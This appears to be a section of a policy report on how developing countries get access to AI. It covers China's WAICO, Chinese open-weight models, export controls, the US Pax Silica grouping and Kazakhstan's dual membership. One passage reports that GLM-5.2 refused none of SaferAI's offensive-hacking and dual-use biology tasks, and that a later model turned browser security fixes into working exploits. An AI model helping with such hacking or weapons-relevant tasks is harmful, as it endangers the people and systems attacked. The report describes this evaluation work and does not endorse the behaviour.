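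Earlier American restrictions could have motivated China's proposal for the organization. Washington had limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced caps on chip exports to most of the world, including nearly all developing countries. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, two months before Li spoke in Shanghai. China was therefore already cut off from the best American chips and had good reason to seek partners, while most developing countries had only been threatened with caps that were later dropped.

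Exclusion is a plausible motive for Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran to join. They were under sanctions well before 2025 and have few other AI groupings to choose from. But sanctions had already pushed them towards China in many fields, so their joining one more Chinese-led body is weak evidence of what exclusion from AI in particular would do to a country like Ghana.

Brazil and Indonesia are more informative. Both signed on 16 July 2026, four months before the US Commerce Department's new licence rule for advanced chips, so the rule does not explain why they joined. The department's stated concern about diverted chips explains the rule better than a wish to punish them for joining, since the rule also covers Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica.

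The June cut-off may have influenced the signing a month later and the governments that followed at the end of July. It affected users everywhere, so a minister in Dodoma or Hanoi could have concluded that American models are unreliable. But the members' leaders didn't give that as a reason in the remarks reported from Shanghai and Moscow.

Russia is interested in membership mainly as a supplier of AI. According to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, and that membership would help it share its work and sell it abroad. He also said Russia wanted transparent rules for technologies that operate across borders, which is at least partly a complaint about dependence on foreign companies.

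Besides the regional office, Tokayev proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road programme and spoke of moving beyond zero-sum competition. Kazakhstan seems to want AI business from any country to pass through it. This is a somewhat ambitious form of hedging, and a country that felt shut out by the West would probably not talk this way.

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, came closest to describing a lack of access. According to the Caixin summary, he asked for practical results, such as wider access for developing countries to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking. These speeches show what Asian governments hope to get from China, but they may not explain why anyone signed, because neither country is among the identified members.

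A different kind of exclusion comes up more often, especially from the two largest sponsors. Their grievance is mostly about who makes the rules and who falls behind, and much less about lost accounts or cancelled chip orders. Xi said that WAICO answered the call of the Global South. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented in the governance of AI. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, describes the aim as preventing a digital inequality that the AI race could make worse.

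If WAICO's sponsors are sincere in the complaint they make most often, a Western consortium would not resolve it by giving every government an account with a superhuman advisor but no vote. Generous access might slow the growth of a rival, but the reason for creating one would remain.

The evidence for sincerity is thin, though. Most of these statements come from Chinese and Russian officials and state media, or from guests at a conference hosted by China, where a prime minister is unlikely to say he signed because China is building a railway in his country. Statements from the eight unidentified African founders would be the best evidence, since the argument is about poor states like them that have few alternatives. For now, their hopes for membership are the least documented part of WAICO's history.

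## Chinese open-weight models as a source of access

A government does not have to join WAICO to use Chinese AI. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day the first 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and put its weights online on 27 July. Togo could have downloaded them four days before it signed, and Zambia could have downloaded them without signing. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, regard access to models as WAICO's main benefit, which they say China has already provided. But non-members received the same access on the same terms, so it gives them little reason to join.

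A ministry can download Kimi K3 without an account with Moonshot, though it has no say in what Moonshot trains next. The ministry does not have to buy anything from China or send any data there, so a download is weak evidence of realignment towards China. Singapore, a founder of the American-led Pax Silica, built a recent model in its national AI programme on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

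Some Chinese scholars still expect open models to bring China influence. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. This is plausible for technical standards, because developers who have built their tools around Alibaba's Qwen will hesitate to switch. It is less plausible for politics, because a team in Singapore can retrain Qwen on its own data, and using the model puts Singapore's diplomats under no obligation to Alibaba.

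### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte. An Nvidia H200, a common AI processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would barely hold the model, with almost no memory left to run it. Two standard servers with eight processors each would be more realistic. They would draw up to about 20 kilowatts, which is not much for a capital city, but they would need a power supply that rarely fails and staff who can keep them running and secure. Two such servers might be enough for a ministry, but not for a whole population.

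The best chips for running these models are American. As Cheung and Wang point out, the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights, but its licence rule of November 2026 covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO. Huawei's chips are an alternative, though not yet a very good one. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, estimates that it takes four of them to match one of Nvidia's, and production is limited. Indonesia could have a Chinese model that nobody can switch off and still depend on the United States for the chips to run it.

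A senior engineer at Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models has little effect on China's security, because most people lack the computing power to do anything threatening with them. That lack of computing power also prevents most people from doing much that is useful with the models.

### Downloads and users

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed three billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reported this as the total for the previous six months, while CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* notes that the figure is Alibaba's own. It is nearly 50% higher than the count from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, which recorded about 2.045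 billion downloads of Qwen in 2026. Even on this lower count, Qwen is far ahead of all of Google's models, with 418 million downloads, and all of Meta's, with 227 million.

Neither figure measures how many people use the models. A download is a request for a file, and an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds thirty a month. Coding agents, AI programs that write software, now add to the traffic too, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of the Hugging Face report. So two billion is almost certainly far too high as a count of users. The total also misses some users, because a hospital network that downloads Qwen once for 10,000 doctors adds only one download, and Hugging Face does not count downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site.

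The same summary attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models with fewer than a billion parameters. Kimi K3 is about three thousand times that size. Most downloads are therefore probably of small models used for jobs such as sorting or searching text, so the download totals are weak evidence of demand for a substitute for Claude.

Derivatives, the new models that people make by modifying an existing one, are somewhat better evidence because each one takes some work to make. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. Hugging Face counts 151,448, about half as many but still 2.6 times the number for Meta.

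These are global totals, so they don't show how much of the activity is in the Global South. Cheung and Wang say uptake has been quick in Africa and Latin America but give no figures. The Next Web reports that Alibaba promotes its models through its cloud business in Southeast Asia and Africa, which shows that it is selling there but not how many customers it has. A Kenyan start-up that uses Qwen on Alibaba's cloud has only hosted access.

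The adoption of Chinese models does not show that exclusion drove anyone to them. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites media reports that European firms, including Siemens, have been experimenting with them. Siemens can buy American AI, so price is a likelier motive than exclusion. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, describes Kimi K3 as much cheaper to operate than the leading American models.

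### How far behind the open models are

A state considering doing without Western access needs to know how much worse the alternative is. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same tester's scores and finds a gap of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Epoch AI, a research group with its own combined index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

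Open models lag further behind on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares about 110 results on 17 benchmarks, found them eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions and four to six months behind on those with public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. A ministry's own problems are not on any public test, so the larger gap may better predict what it would experience, although newer models may have narrowed it.

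The gap in cybersecurity is also wider than the headline figure of three months. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

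A delay of this size hardly matters for much of what governments do, since a six-month-old model can still translate a tax form. It matters more in a contest such as Zambia's debt talks. If the creditors' model finds a weakness in a proposed repayment schedule that Zambia's model misses, Zambia may lose money, even if its model would have seemed very good a year earlier. The delay also matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have a model six months newer than the defender's.

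Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI progress speeds up, four months will cover a larger difference in ability, and a model a few months behind a superhuman advisor might not yet be superhuman. The comparisons also cover only the best open model and the closed models that companies have released. A country that can only run a small model is further behind than these figures indicate, and nobody outside the laboratories can measure the gap to their unreleased models.

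An excluded state could probably manage most public services with Chinese open-weight models if it had the hardware, but it would have more reason to worry about negotiations and security.

### Safety tests and Chinese replies

AISI's hacking tests also measure danger, since a thief could use the same model as a ministry to find flaws. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one of AISI's two methods used 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work that needs no technical training to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI sees open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also recognises the advantages of private use, lower cost and a model that no provider can shut down, and thinks governments have to weigh these against the risk.

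SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is a poor result, though refusals in an open-weight model mostly deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, and GLM-5.2 apparently would not have deterred even those people.

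The risk also falls on countries that do not choose Chinese models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the later GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A government office in Accra that has never used a Chinese model could be vulnerable to such an attack.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. A model that never learned to hack is harder to misuse than one that only learned to refuse, though someone with the data and computing power could still teach it. The evidence that the removal worked comes from Moonshot itself. If it did work, it also made the model less useful to a poor country that wants to find security flaws in its own systems.

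Some Chinese scholars would go further and keep certain weights private. At a discussion held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University raised the problem that neither developers nor regulators can see where published weights go. Huang Li, whom Cheung and Wang also cite, proposes a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read strictly, the vulnerability clause would cover most of the models that AISI tests. The ban would protect the office in Accra from some attacks but deprive it of the best open models.

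### Beijing's new limits

The Chinese government began considering its own restrictions on overseas access to AI models in the same month it founded WAICO. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Financial Times later reported that the commerce ministry had discussed whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' weights, according to OODA Loop's summary, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Under such a restriction, foreign customers could still use hosted models. In August Chatham House warned that such limits would make Chinese models less attractive abroad.

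On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. In AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, the commerce ministry's reasons include preventing the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. The ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The draft leaves out technology that is already public, so it would not restrict existing copies of Kimi K3.

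Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports the draft's thresholds for large models, as explained by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. A model meets them if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data", and ban the export of those trained on "core data".

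Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places in the three-trillion class, very probably does too. The top-ten threshold matters more in the long run because it rises with the frontier. An open model good enough to replace Western access would very likely be in the top ten, so the controls would cover the models an excluded state would most want. They would mostly not cover small models, which make up most downloads.

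Restricted models can still be exported, and so far the controls look mild. The ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes as automatic. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. Yuyuan Tantian reports that within a week DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, so even a model of that size could still leave China after registration began. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no sign of a final version.

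The draft does not restrict the use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. This makes sense for Beijing, since the model stays on its owner's computers. But it does little for a foreign ministry that worries about being cut off, because hosted access is the easiest kind to withdraw.

### Is China's offer more dependable?

Access through Chinese open-weight models is more dependable for a country that already has a copy and can run it. An American order cut off access to two Claude models in June 2026, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing could do the same to such a copy of Kimi K3. China has not imposed a comparable cut-off on users of its hosted models either, but those models have been widely used abroad for only a few years.

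If Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, a ministry with K3.1 Pro would go from about three months behind the frontier to about fifteen in a year. The widest gap *How far behind is open-source AI?* records is just under ten months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The ministry could switch to open-weight models from Meta or Nvidia, but it would then depend on American developers. It would also have fewer strong models to choose from, since BOFIT counts four Chinese models among the five best open ones.

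Even if Beijing let companies keep publishing weights, they might stop for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about revenue from hosted access. Alibaba has also said that it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 and opened its models after DeepSeek's success showed that giving away weights could win customers. It could close them again if its commercial interests changed.

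China's strategic reasons for openness may not last either. Cheung and Wang attribute this openness largely to a shortage of computing power, because developers around the world can help improve open models faster than China could with its own hardware alone. Liang puts China's computing power at 5% of America's, while the UN panel's figures for large supercomputers imply about 20%. The shortage is severe on either estimate. If China caught up, it would need less outside help and have more to lose by giving its best models away.

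Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, has proposed three levels of control for open-source AI. Developers would register basic technology, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. The proposal is not law, but under it a superhuman advisor built in China would almost certainly be closed. Zambia would then have to ask Beijing for an account, much as it would have to ask the Western consortium.

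## Pax Silica and the American demand to choose

The United States has the best models and chips, so it could do more for an AI-poor country than China can. It mostly offers developing countries the chance to buy these products, along with investment in mines, factories and shipping. In August 2026 a leaked draft letter showed that the State Department was considering adding a condition that members of Pax Silica, its main AI grouping, stay out of rival groupings. No other government in this competition has come so close to telling states to choose a side, and the responses of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are early evidence of how states react.

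### Four programmes

The oldest part of the offer is the American AI Exports Program of 2025, a sales programme. Companies assemble packages ranging from computing hardware to finished applications, and the Secretary of Commerce decides which ones get government support. The Commerce Department's export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, lists possible forms of support, including government advocacy, federal financing and faster review of export licences, but does not name a sum.

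All of this support goes to the exporter. A buyer such as Kenya would pay for the system, perhaps with an American loan, and would then depend on American suppliers for its chips, its models and the software that runs on them. The faster licensing could still be quite valuable to Brazil and Indonesia, which the November licence rule covers.

Washington presents these sales as a route to independence. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" and rejects global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty". A month earlier, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, had told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default". The two aims are partly compatible, because a ministry can use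 an American system and still keep its data in its own country. But it would need American permission to buy more chips, and the White House is not offering it a vote on any decisions.

Helberg is also the main promoter of Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The group's declaration is non-binding. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) describes it as a set of shared expectations about trusted supply chains, secure infrastructure, the screening of foreign investment and the protection of sensitive technology. Members also pledge to reduce excessive dependencies, including on China, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

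In return, members can join shared investments in AI-related projects. A mining country might agree to scrutinise a Chinese bid for one of its ports more closely, and hope that American or Gulf investors will build it a refinery. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a data graphic with a short commentary, says members also get privileged access to chips and computing power. That would be a much better deal, but Singapore was subject to the same licence rule even though it was a founding member.

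The AI Opportunity Statement of 25 June 2026 is wider and vaguer. The full text, reproduced in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about a page long. Signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint work on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and hope to attract private money into data centres. They also intend to expand access to computing power and will "explore" exporting AI systems together. The commitments are all worded this loosely ("aim", "seek", "endeavor"), so a signatory gives up almost nothing by joining and has no grounds for complaint if the benefits don't arrive.

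The statement includes no funding and doesn't mention AI safety, which is a little surprising in an agreement about spreading AI to 35 countries. It also contains no promise to stay out of other groups, so a government that signed in June had no reason to think it was choosing between Washington and Beijing.

The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed on 15 November, is the narrowest of the four and the most concerned with security. The United States signed with India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and Britain. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge and manufacturing skill behind it, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding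 sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) emphasises stopping unauthorised transfers and misuse.

The ten also promised to coordinate against economic coercion and to set up five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and resilience. These groups are the closest the American offer comes to giving members a say over the rules, and so far India, Qatar and the Emirates are the only members from outside the circle of rich American allies that will sit in them. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. The declaration does not name China, but the Chinese reply, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and lose American firms customers.

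### The money

Most accounts of American spending on Pax Silica are based on two figures, $250 million for a fund and $50 million for a project in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no evidence that either sum had been committed.

On 26 March the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It also hoped for private investment and money from sovereign wealth funds. Congress has to appropriate the aid money and the department has to commit it to a recipient before anyone is paid. The records that Bureaucracy Times examined do not establish how much of the $250 million had been appropriated, committed or paid.

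Even the whole sum, shared evenly among America's 24 partners in Pax Silica, would come to only a little over $10 million each. It would pay for mineral processing and factories, which a country needs to supply the AI industry, but it would do little for a health ministry that wants to use AI.

The Panama project, called the Silicon Highway, would use AI to compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. Customs officers would use the results to decide which containers to inspect. The State Department invited applications on 12 August and closed the competition on 20 August, giving applicants only eight days to design an international customs system. It offered up to $50 million, which had to cover both the pilot in Panama and any expansion to other countries. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. This may be a clerical error, but by 17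 November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the award or begun work.

The amount Washington has committed is therefore unknown and may be close to nothing. Xi attached no budget to his training places, so both governments are asking developing countries to respond to promises without saying how much money is behind them.

### What the developing members bring

The reports on Pax Silica name six members that are developing countries under a generous definition. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are far richer than most of Europe, but diplomats usually count them as part of the Global South.

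| Country | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Chile | Copper and lithium |
| India | A very large market and many engineers |
| Kazakhstan | Uranium, industrial metals and an overland route to Europe |
| Philippines | Minerals and land for an industrial hub |
| Qatar | Capital and energy |
| United Arab Emirates | Capital, energy and data centres |

Chile's place in the table is the least certain because it rests on Voronoi, which also describes Vietnam as undecided four weeks after Vietnam had signed up to WAICO. Panama would bring its canal and ports, but it is unclear whether it has signed the declaration or is only the site of the pilot.

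Minerals come up so often because China dominates the supply of rare earths. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* says China accounts for 60% of the world's rare earth supplies, has a near-monopoly on refining, and has used this position against both Japan and the United States. Washington needs other suppliers, and Kazakhstan is an obvious one. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. The country also produces copper, titanium and beryllium, and plans to add gallium and tungsten.

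Every country on the list has something the United States wants. Zambia could probably get considered because it has copper, but Malawi would have much less to offer. If a Western consortium gave states access to a superhuman advisor on the same basis, it would mainly exclude the poorest, which would also have the least to offer a rival.

Membership can also cause problems at home. The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial hub the size of some 3,000 football fields at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The government estimates that the hub could use 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against it and that tens of thousands of people have protested, partly because it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. A future Philippine government might leave Pax Silica because of the hub's water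 use, even if China had offered it nothing.

### The letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters revealed the State Department's draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. TechCentral, a South African news site, republished the report as *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world's AI alliances*. The draft tells the signatories that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment, not merely a subscription, and that they should "choose deliberately". Members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to the draft.

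The draft names neither China nor WAICO, though WAICO is very likely the initiative it refers to. An American official told Reuters anonymously that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The State Department declined to comment on a leaked document. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would hold back AI everywhere and serve nobody's interests.

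Oddly, the letter goes to 35 countries, but its condition applies to the Pax Silica Declaration, which only 25 had signed by August. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain signed the statement in June without joining Pax Silica. For a country in that position, the letter would be a warning about the condition for joining, and would not require it to leave anything.

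The phrase about conflicting expectations is even more open to interpretation. WAICO's treaty is hard to find, so outsiders can't easily tell what WAICO expects of anyone. According to The Times of Central Asia, a summary published by Kazakhstan presents the organisation as civilian cooperation and mentions no duties on data sharing, computing power, procurement or controlled technology. On that reading, Kazakhstan could plausibly reply that it has no conflict to resolve. Washington could equally decide that any Chinese-led body inherently conflicts with Pax Silica. The draft sets no test for deciding this. It also sets no deadline and describes no penalty, according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026), which draws on a report in Tech Times.

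In August the draft was undated and unsent, and officials could still have changed it. Little is known about what happened to it later. Allen Alekeyev still describes it as unsent in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), a 9 November opinion piece in The Astana Times, but he may be relying on the August report. By early December there was no public sign that any government had received it.

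The State Department may have dropped the idea, or it may be waiting. President Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen the week after the San Francisco signing, an awkward time to order 35 countries out of a Chinese organisation. The San Francisco Declaration may also have made the letter less necessary. It created a smaller group for the most sensitive work, so Washington can keep Kazakhstan's uranium in Pax Silica without including Kazakhstan in the discussions about protecting technology. No official has given this as the reason for the smaller group, but Kazakhstan was not among the ten.

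### Is exclusivity worth the price?

Washington's first argument is about trust. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the June summit that Pax Silica existed to keep these technologies "in trusted hands", Focus Taiwan reported. The anonymous official, discussing the letter, similarly found it difficult to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. This concern has some merit. A working group on protecting technology will presumably discuss how smugglers obtain chips and which ports are badly guarded. A government that also meets Chinese officials every month could pass some of this on, perhaps only through carelessness.

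Beyond secrecy, the United States hopes to starve China of the resources it needs to build the most advanced AI, according to Reuters. Exclusivity would help if it led members to sell China fewer minerals or less computing power. But WAICO is not known to trade in either, so a country could resign from it and keep selling China what it sold before.

Membership is also a poor guide to where chips are diverted. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, is not among WAICO's known members and has signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet the Commerce Department considers it a place where diversion is more likely than usual. Diversion happens through companies, resellers and rented data centres, so an official trying to prevent it would learn more from a country's customs records than from the list of organisations it has joined.

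Helberg himself has suggested a more precise approach. At the Hudson Institute in January, before WAICO existed, he was asked about countries close to China, such as Kazakhstan. He replied that minerals and chip manufacturing raise "different levels of sensitivity", and spoke of strict standards and "trust but verify". The Times of Central Asia applies this to the present dispute and argues that WAICO membership matters more for projects involving data or advanced technology than for a mine. It adds that Kazakhstan has tightened its controls on goods with military uses and now tracks them electronically. The owners of an advisor could similarly answer a hedging state's questions about crops and hospitals but refuse it details of the system's security, regardless of which other bodies the state belonged to.

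Critics usually object that demanding exclusivity drives away the states it is meant to hold. The China analyst Rui Ma, cited by bne IntelliNews, thinks the approach could do Washington more harm than good, because countries would come to see American supply chains as a means of pressure. The same article notes that Washington brought Kazakhstan into Pax Silica largely for its minerals, so expelling it would damage the supply chains the group exists to build. The Next Web quotes Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accuses the United States of drawing a "digital curtain" across the world market. Li is not neutral, but an Uzbek minister might well agree with him.

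Pressure sometimes works. G42, an AI company in the Emirates, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei as it aligned more closely with the United States. The Emirates wanted large numbers of advanced chips, which only American firms could supply, so Washington had a great deal to withhold. AI chips also need replacing every few years, which gives the supplier repeated chances to apply pressure. bne IntelliNews sees this as the real means of enforcing the letter, though the draft doesn't mention it.

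The difference between the Emirates and Kazakhstan probably lies in what each stood to gain. The Emirates gained access to frontier AI by giving up a Chinese supplier, while the draft letter would have asked Kazakhstan to leave a Chinese-led organisation just to keep the position it already had. A letter offering a guaranteed supply of chips to states that left WAICO would be a better test of American pressure.

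Members could also try to bargain for better terms. The Asia Society (2026) suggests that South-East Asian states negotiate as a bloc and ask for processing plants instead of raw mining, technology transfers, and advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. Partners have no guarantee of such notice now. When Anthropic disabled two Claude models in June, users in Pax Silica countries lost access along with everyone else. But several of the region's governments had already made separate deals over their minerals, which left them with less to bargain with.

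### Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed in Washington. Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) shows that the country also signed the AI Opportunity Statement. On 16 July, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. It is still the only country known to have joined both groups, and Reuters reported that its double membership had alarmed Washington.

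When Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai, it had just been welcomed into the American group and nobody had yet told it to choose, so exclusion can't explain its decision. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. The United States has the leading AI companies and money to invest, while China is next door, trades heavily with Kazakhstan and offers its technology more freely. Kazakhstan has kept up ties with competing powers in oil, mining and transport for decades, and it treated AI the same way.

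The leak did not visibly change Kazakhstan's behaviour, and Kazakh officials made no public comment. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The two countries are also developing AI models for managing water through a project called DeepBas. Eurasianet treats such projects as signs that Kazakhstan is unwilling to give way. The academies had probably begun negotiating before the Reuters report, but Kazakhstan could have postponed the ceremony and didn't.

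Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that an attempt to pressure his country would fail. He thinks Kazakhstan is closer to the Chinese approach, which he describes as open source without restrictions. That description became harder to defend two months later, when Beijing published draft export controls on large models. Kazakhstan and the United States are already negotiating over mineral deposits that Washington wants, and he argues more convincingly that countries in such a relationship usually try to reach an agreement.

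By Alekeyev's account, Kazakhstan was still in both groups on 9 November. He says it gives Washington a platform for promoting its norms and gives Beijing a presence in its institutions. Kazakhstan's domestic projects also involve both countries. It launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use generative AI under licences from OpenAI. On 6 November it hosted a summit on AI and security with the King of Jordan, in an attempt to be a place where others discuss the rules.

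Few countries could copy this. Kazakhstan supplies more than a quarter of the uranium for American reactors, so its government can ignore a leaked letter with some confidence. Its example shows that a state with something to sell will try to keep both suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence of what Togo would do if Washington made the same demand.

Uzbekistan has less leverage and has been more outspoken. It has signed the WAICO agreement and is not known to have joined Pax Silica, but it wants more cooperation with the United States on AI. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, spoke at a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August, ten days after the leak. According to Eurasianet, he said that American companies offer cutting-edge chips and models, that China offers open-source models at much lower prices, and that "we would like to have access to both".

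His reasoning is commercial. Uzbekistan wants American products for some jobs and Chinese ones for others, much as it might buy aircraft from one country and buses from another. If most developing countries see the matter this way, they would lose something whichever side they chose, and they would have good reason to delay answering a demand to choose. Khodjaev did not say which side Uzbekistan would choose if it had to. The country has not had to decide, because the letter has not been sent.

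There is no sign that Uzbekistan has changed course since. WAICO had the same number of members in November as in August, so any member that left must have been replaced. The leak does not seem to have caused any member to leave. It may have discouraged others from joining, because WAICO stopped growing at about that time, but one would also expect a lull after the early signatures if the keenest governments signed first.

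### Who belongs to what

The latest published totals are 38 members for WAICO, 25 signatories for Pax Silica and 35 for the AI Opportunity Statement. The WAICO figure dates from November. Both American figures date from August and appear in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Of the UN's 193 members, 61 are in exactly one of WAICO and Pax Silica, Kazakhstan is in both, and 131 are in neither.

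| Membership | Number of states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO only | 37 | Russia |
| WAICO, Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement | 1 | Kazakhstan |
| Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement | 24 | Qatar |
| AI Opportunity Statement only | 10 | Bahrain |
| None of the three | 121 | |

These numbers are estimates, since checking them would require complete lists of names. They assume that every Pax Silica signatory also signed the statement, that all the signatories are UN members, and that Kazakhstan is the only WAICO member on either American list. The last assumption is the weakest, since 14 of WAICO's 38 members remain unidentified. Each additional WAICO member that signed the statement would add one state to the bottom row. Voronoi's claim that roughly ninety countries have picked a camp is too high on any of these counts, which put 72 states in at least one group.

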